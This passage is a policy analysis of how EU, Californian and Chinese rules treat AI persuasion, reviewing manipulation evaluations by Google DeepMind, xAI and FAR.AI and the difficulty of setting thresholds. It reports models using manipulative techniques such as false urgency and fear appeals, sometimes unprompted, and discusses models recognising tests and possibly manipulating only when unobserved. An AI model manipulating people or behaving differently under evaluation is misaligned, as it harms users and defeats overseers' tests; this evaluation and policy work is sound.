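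If reach determines how much damage a persuasive model can do, that partly supports the Chinese approach of supervising services open to the public and paying more attention to the largest. But the Chinese safety standard doesn't include a test of how persuasive those services are. The experiments took place mainly in Britain and the United States, where people can find opposing views elsewhere. In a country where officials restrict those views, a slanted chatbot might have a larger and more lasting effect.

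The evidence fits California's decision to leave persuasion out of a definition based on single incidents with mass deaths or huge financial losses. Nothing in these studies suggests that a chatbot could cause such an incident by persuading people. The donation experiment comes closest, because a model that raises three times as much as a professional fundraiser might also be good at fraud, which SB 53 covers in some circumstances. But participants were giving away pennies from a bonus they had just received, and persuading someone to empty a savings account is much harder.

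The studies give less support to also leaving persuasion out of SB 53's disclosure duties. The effects are large enough, and real use uncertain enough, that figures from developers would be valuable. For instance, developers could report how often people discuss elections with their assistants. That figure changes the calculation most and is the hardest for outside researchers to obtain.

All three jurisdictions also require some bots to identify themselves, but these rules may do less than legislators hope. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human. Voters still have a right to know what they are talking to, but the label is unlikely to protect them from being persuaded. Disclosing who is behind the bot might work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive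 abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Voters who learned that an assistant was run for a candidate might become similarly cautious.

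## Can manipulation be measured against a threshold?

The persuasion experiments show how far a conversation can move people on a 100-point scale. A rule for frontier models also needs a level at which a developer must restrict or withhold a model. The EU Code has companies set their own levels for manipulation. Google has described its level in words but given no number. xAI, the company behind Grok, has published a test score but not what score would be too high.

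### Why a threshold is hard to set

Tests of hacking ability have an obvious unit, the solved challenge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer set that simulates complete attacks. Experts can agree on whether the model solved a challenge even if they disagree about how many solved challenges should cause alarm.

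Manipulation has no single unit in which to set a threshold. Suppose one model moves average opinion on a tax by 12 points using accurate arguments, and another moves it by 4 points by frightening people with exaggerated claims. A 10-point limit on opinion change would catch only the first model, although only the second would break a limit on dishonest methods. A limit that combined the two measures would need an agreed way to weigh them against each other, which nobody has proposed.

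Manipulation also lacks a single event to test for. A cyberattack succeeds or fails on a particular day, but influence on public opinion can build up over thousands of conversations that each look harmless. China's safety standard can set a clear pass mark of 90% acceptable answers because it scores the content of answers rather than their influence.

### Trials with human participants

The most direct test is to let a model try to change people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine such studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which developed the model.

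Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment choice or a pair of food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to win them over to one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other half they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

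Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate some of a £3 bonus (or a similar sum in dollars or rupees) to a campaign group, which the researchers later explained was fictitious.

The researchers scored the model on whether people changed sides, became more convinced or acted. For each outcome, they compared the odds among people who talked to the model with the odds among people who read the cards. If 20 of every 100 card readers change sides, compared with 33 of every 100 people who talk to the model, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 1:2, so the odds ratio is roughly 2. The ratio would also be about 2 if only 1 in 100 card readers and 2 in 100 people who talked to the model changed sides. A threshold based on this ratio would treat the two results alike, even though the model changes 13 extra minds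 per 100 people in the first case and one in the second.

The model did best in finance. On public policy, it changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards, but made no significant difference to donations. It did worst in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

Part of the health result may be due to the cards. The researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, and participants may have trusted these more than the analysts' opinions and search results used in the other studies. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by choosing more persuasive cards for the comparison.

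Results from India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the three countries is in the EU, so even this large study may not show how the model would affect Polish or Portuguese voters.

The trials also measure effects that are far removed from the harms the rules address. Researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they have to infer large-scale harm from decisions about a few pounds. People recruited from crowd-work websites are poor substitutes for the central bankers and generals whom the Code's definition covers. Akbulut and colleagues did not test using the model to write posts for someone else's campaign, although the Code covers what a model enables other people to do.

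### Simulated targets

Developers can test a model more cheaply by replacing the human participant with another AI model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI created. One model has to get another to say a secret codeword without saying the word itself. If the codeword is "umbrella", it might ask what to pack for a wet holiday. The first model loses if the other guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

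Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a smaller xAI model, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI argued that a model that does badly in such a simple game is unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion.

That conclusion holds only if winning the game requires the same skills as changing someone's political views. But a player can get someone to say "umbrella" without changing their beliefs. Grok 4.20's lower score is another reason for caution, since it did better than Grok 4 on most of the card's tests of scientific knowledge and hacking. It may be worse at manipulation, or the game may measure something else. The card includes no human score for comparison. xAI also ran the test on a single agent, although customers can use a version in which several agents work together.

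Simulated targets let a developer play thousands of games with each new version of a model without putting anyone at risk, so they suit the lighter checks that the Code requires throughout a model's development. But a simulated person may be more gullible or more stubborn than a real one. Simulation can also change how the model behaves. In Google's research, the model used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations than in real ones.

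### Tests of a model's tendency to manipulate

A model may be capable of manipulating people but rarely do so unless someone tells it to. To measure a model's tendency to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues used a separate AI model to check replies in the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They compared its ratings with people's to see how reliable it was.

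When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of the techniques, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the secret goal. The second figure matters because an ordinary business might tell a model to promote a product without intending it to manipulate anyone.

More frequent manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy and health studies, conversations with manipulative instructions usually changed no more minds than those without them, except among health participants who initially held the opposing view. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attacking other groups and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear because a participant was already resisting. If the techniques did cause these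 differences, a rule limiting appeals to fear could push developers towards models that manipulate less often but more effectively.

An appeal to fear can also be justified. If a model tells someone that their house may flood tonight, the warning may be frightening, accurate and necessary. Counting techniques can't by itself show whether the fear was warranted.

A simpler test is whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful when a user tells it to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on several rounds of such tests. It found that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. GPT and Claude models later improved, while Gemini got worse.

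Google's own tests had similar results. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without instructions to manipulate. Google found no evidence that this made it better at changing minds.

Tests of tendency can also fail because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A model that manipulated only when it detected no evaluation would pass. In xAI's safety audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour, Grok 4.20's output mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that the model could have recognised tests more often without mentioning it.

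### What developers have chosen

Google DeepMind has the most developed public approach. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework and set a "critical capability level" for it (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if additional harm "at severe scale" can reasonably be expected as a result. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

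The framework gives no number for any of those words. The 2026 version also added lower levels for significant but less than severe harm from weapons of mass destruction, and for models that could evade oversight. It did not add one for manipulation, so a model whose manipulation caused significant harm could remain below every level in the framework.

Google's first published assessment against the level, for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, used a trial with 610 people in Britain. The model was significantly more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds", the warning points it sets below a critical level. Google doesn't give the alert threshold in the section on manipulation, so outsiders can't judge how close the results came to it.

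A trial of this size can also miss a real increase in a model's ability to change minds. Suppose 400 people talk to each of two models, and about 30% change sides after talking to the older one. The margin of error on the difference would be around six percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a four-point increase with the newer model. After five such increases, the latest model would change 20 more minds per hundred than the original, but every comparison with the previous model could have missed the change. Google's comparison with the cards offers some protection, but only if Google keeps the cards the same and decides in advance how large a gap is too large.

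xAI lists harmful manipulation in its card alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and warns that models with superhuman abilities could "erode societal epistemology" (roughly, damage a society's ability to work out what is true). That is a serious danger to assess with a codeword game. The card's section on manipulation also sets no level at which xAI would add safeguards.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework focused on risks that were, among other things, measurable, severe and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Even if persuasion had been easier to measure, it might not have stayed in the framework, because changes in public opinion are usually slow and may be reversible.

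Anthropic published a persuasion experiment in 2024, but has set the thresholds in its main safety policy for other dangers, such as biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation.

These choices, along with the experiments and the Chinese voluntary framework described earlier, give very different impressions of how dangerous current models are:

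| Standard | Result | What a regulator might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| As persuasive as a professional canvasser | Leading models did better in the 2026 experiments | The models are already over the line |
| The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines | Most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone | Early warning |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability level | Gemini 3 Pro was below the level and its alert threshold | No extra safeguards needed yet |
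| xAI's codeword game | Grok 4.20 won 8% of games | No significant risk |

The tests involved different models, which may explain some of the disagreement, but most of it probably comes from the standards. A company that chose the professional canvasser as its limit might have to restrict a model that another company could release under a limit based on severe harm.

### Does the legal list change what companies assess?

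The EU Code lists manipulation and SB 53 doesn't, so comparing companies' documents under the two could show whether legal lists affect which risks companies cover. If they do, some companies are likely to assess manipulation in their EU documents but omit it from those they publish for California.

No public pair of documents clearly shows this. Google uses one framework that covers manipulation for all its users. xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, published its manipulation result in a public system card. The card refers to the company's "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a name very close to SB 53's term for the document it requires. The name suggests, but doesn't prove, that xAI has one framework for both jurisdictions.

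Anthropic comes closest to the expected pattern. When it announced its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it said the framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. As a signatory of the Code, it also has to assess manipulation for the AI Office. OpenAI has the same duty, although it dropped persuasion from its own framework. But companies' full reports to the AI Office are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether either company tests real people, uses a codeword game or only reviews the literature.

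The Code seems to influence how companies write their frameworks. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, hosts a framework in which one developer commits to assessing "systemic risks" and names the Code's four specified risks as the main ones. But copying a list is easy, so this reveals little about the quality of the developer's tests.

If companies do prefer one public document for every market, Californians may learn about manipulation tests because of a European rule.

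### The taskforce looks for common scenarios

Companies could set comparable thresholds more easily if they agreed on what to test. The AI Office and the companies that had signed the Code held the third meeting of their Signatory Taskforce in March 2026. According to CADE, they discussed how to define realistic scenarios in which people might encounter harmful manipulation, including through chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. Developers would use these scenarios to design tests.

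Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, proposed sorting the scenarios by context of exposure, the setting in which the model's output reaches people. This is useful because each setting needs a different test. A human trial can imitate a conversation with an assistant about an election fairly well. To test a swarm of AI accounts on a local forum, a developer would have to show participants a whole thread and measure both their own views and what they think their neighbours believe.

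The taskforce also discussed combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach dangerous capabilities. The Code permits this, and it could work well for hacking if companies agree on a set of challenges. For manipulation, a combined forecast would mean little while one company defines its level by severe harm and another might define its level by comparison with a human canvasser.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risks using data on how people use models after release. It doesn't mention manipulation, but such data could replace the weakest assumption in the earlier vote calculation, the share of people who have a political conversation with an AI.

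The AI Office also warned companies to use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses let a developer relax its approach because competitors are releasing potentially unsafe models. Google's framework similarly lets the company consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If five popular assistants were equally manipulative, each developer could argue that its own added little to the danger, and none would have to change.

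### Should lawmakers list a risk that nobody can measure well?

Critics can argue that a risk without a reliable test doesn't belong in a frontier rule, because a weak test can do more damage than no test. If a company reports that its model did badly in a codeword game, the public may believe that someone has checked whether the model can manipulate voters. The company also has little reason to pay for a trial with thousands of people once it learns that a cheap test is enough.

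Enforcement is also difficult because the AI Office can ask a company to justify its tiers but has no accepted standard for showing that a tier is too high. A careful company can't know in advance what would satisfy officials who may fine it. Any money it spends preparing for that uncertainty can't go toward tests for biological weapons.

The counterargument is that companies will develop better tests only if someone requires them to look for manipulation. Google introduced its manipulation level two months after the Commission published the final Code, and used the Code's name for the risk. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google DeepMind representative said the company had developed a new set of evaluations for this risk. Google published its first results that November and a much larger set of trials the following March.

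The timing makes it plausible that the Code encouraged this work, but the Code can't have been the only cause. The trials build on a classification of manipulative techniques that Google researchers published in 2024, months before the Code's first draft. OpenAI designed MakeMeSay and Anthropic ran its persuasion experiment without being legally required to.

Companies can also stop testing for manipulation, as OpenAI's decision in 2025 shows. A legal list of risks probably does more to keep existing tests going than to prompt new ones, especially when the results might delay a profitable model. Under the Code, OpenAI still has to assess manipulation, whatever its own framework tracks.

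Listing a risk doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, though. In November 2025, Google described its work on both manipulation and models that escape control as exploratory. By April 2026, it had set a level for models' ability to evade oversight and attached regular risk assessments to it, while the manipulation level remained exploratory. The EU lists both risks, so its list can't explain the difference. Google may have found evasion easier to test, or more urgent.

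The reply is therefore a convincing case for requiring companies to test for manipulation and disclose the results, but a much weaker case for making them withhold a model because of one score. The Code combines both requirements, since companies must act on the risk tiers they set themselves. However, the AI Office could concentrate on the quality of the tests until there is a threshold worth enforcing.

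The Code gives officials some basis for doing this. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute says companies will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A low score in a codeword game doesn't rule it out conclusively. Another recital encourages companies to share evaluation methods. Akbulut and colleagues have published their study materials, so a rival company could run much the same trial on its own model.

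Officials could ask companies to improve their trials without deciding how much persuasion is too much. Companies could publish their alert threshold before running a trial, use the same comparison cards, recruit people in several EU countries and contact them again a month later. They could also recruit enough participants to detect the difference that the companies say would worry them.

The experts who chaired the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review around July 2027. By then the AI Office should be able to check whether models that score worse in these tests also cause more problems in use. If they don't, and nobody has found a better test, Hugging Face's suggestion to move manipulation to the optional list would be worth reconsidering.
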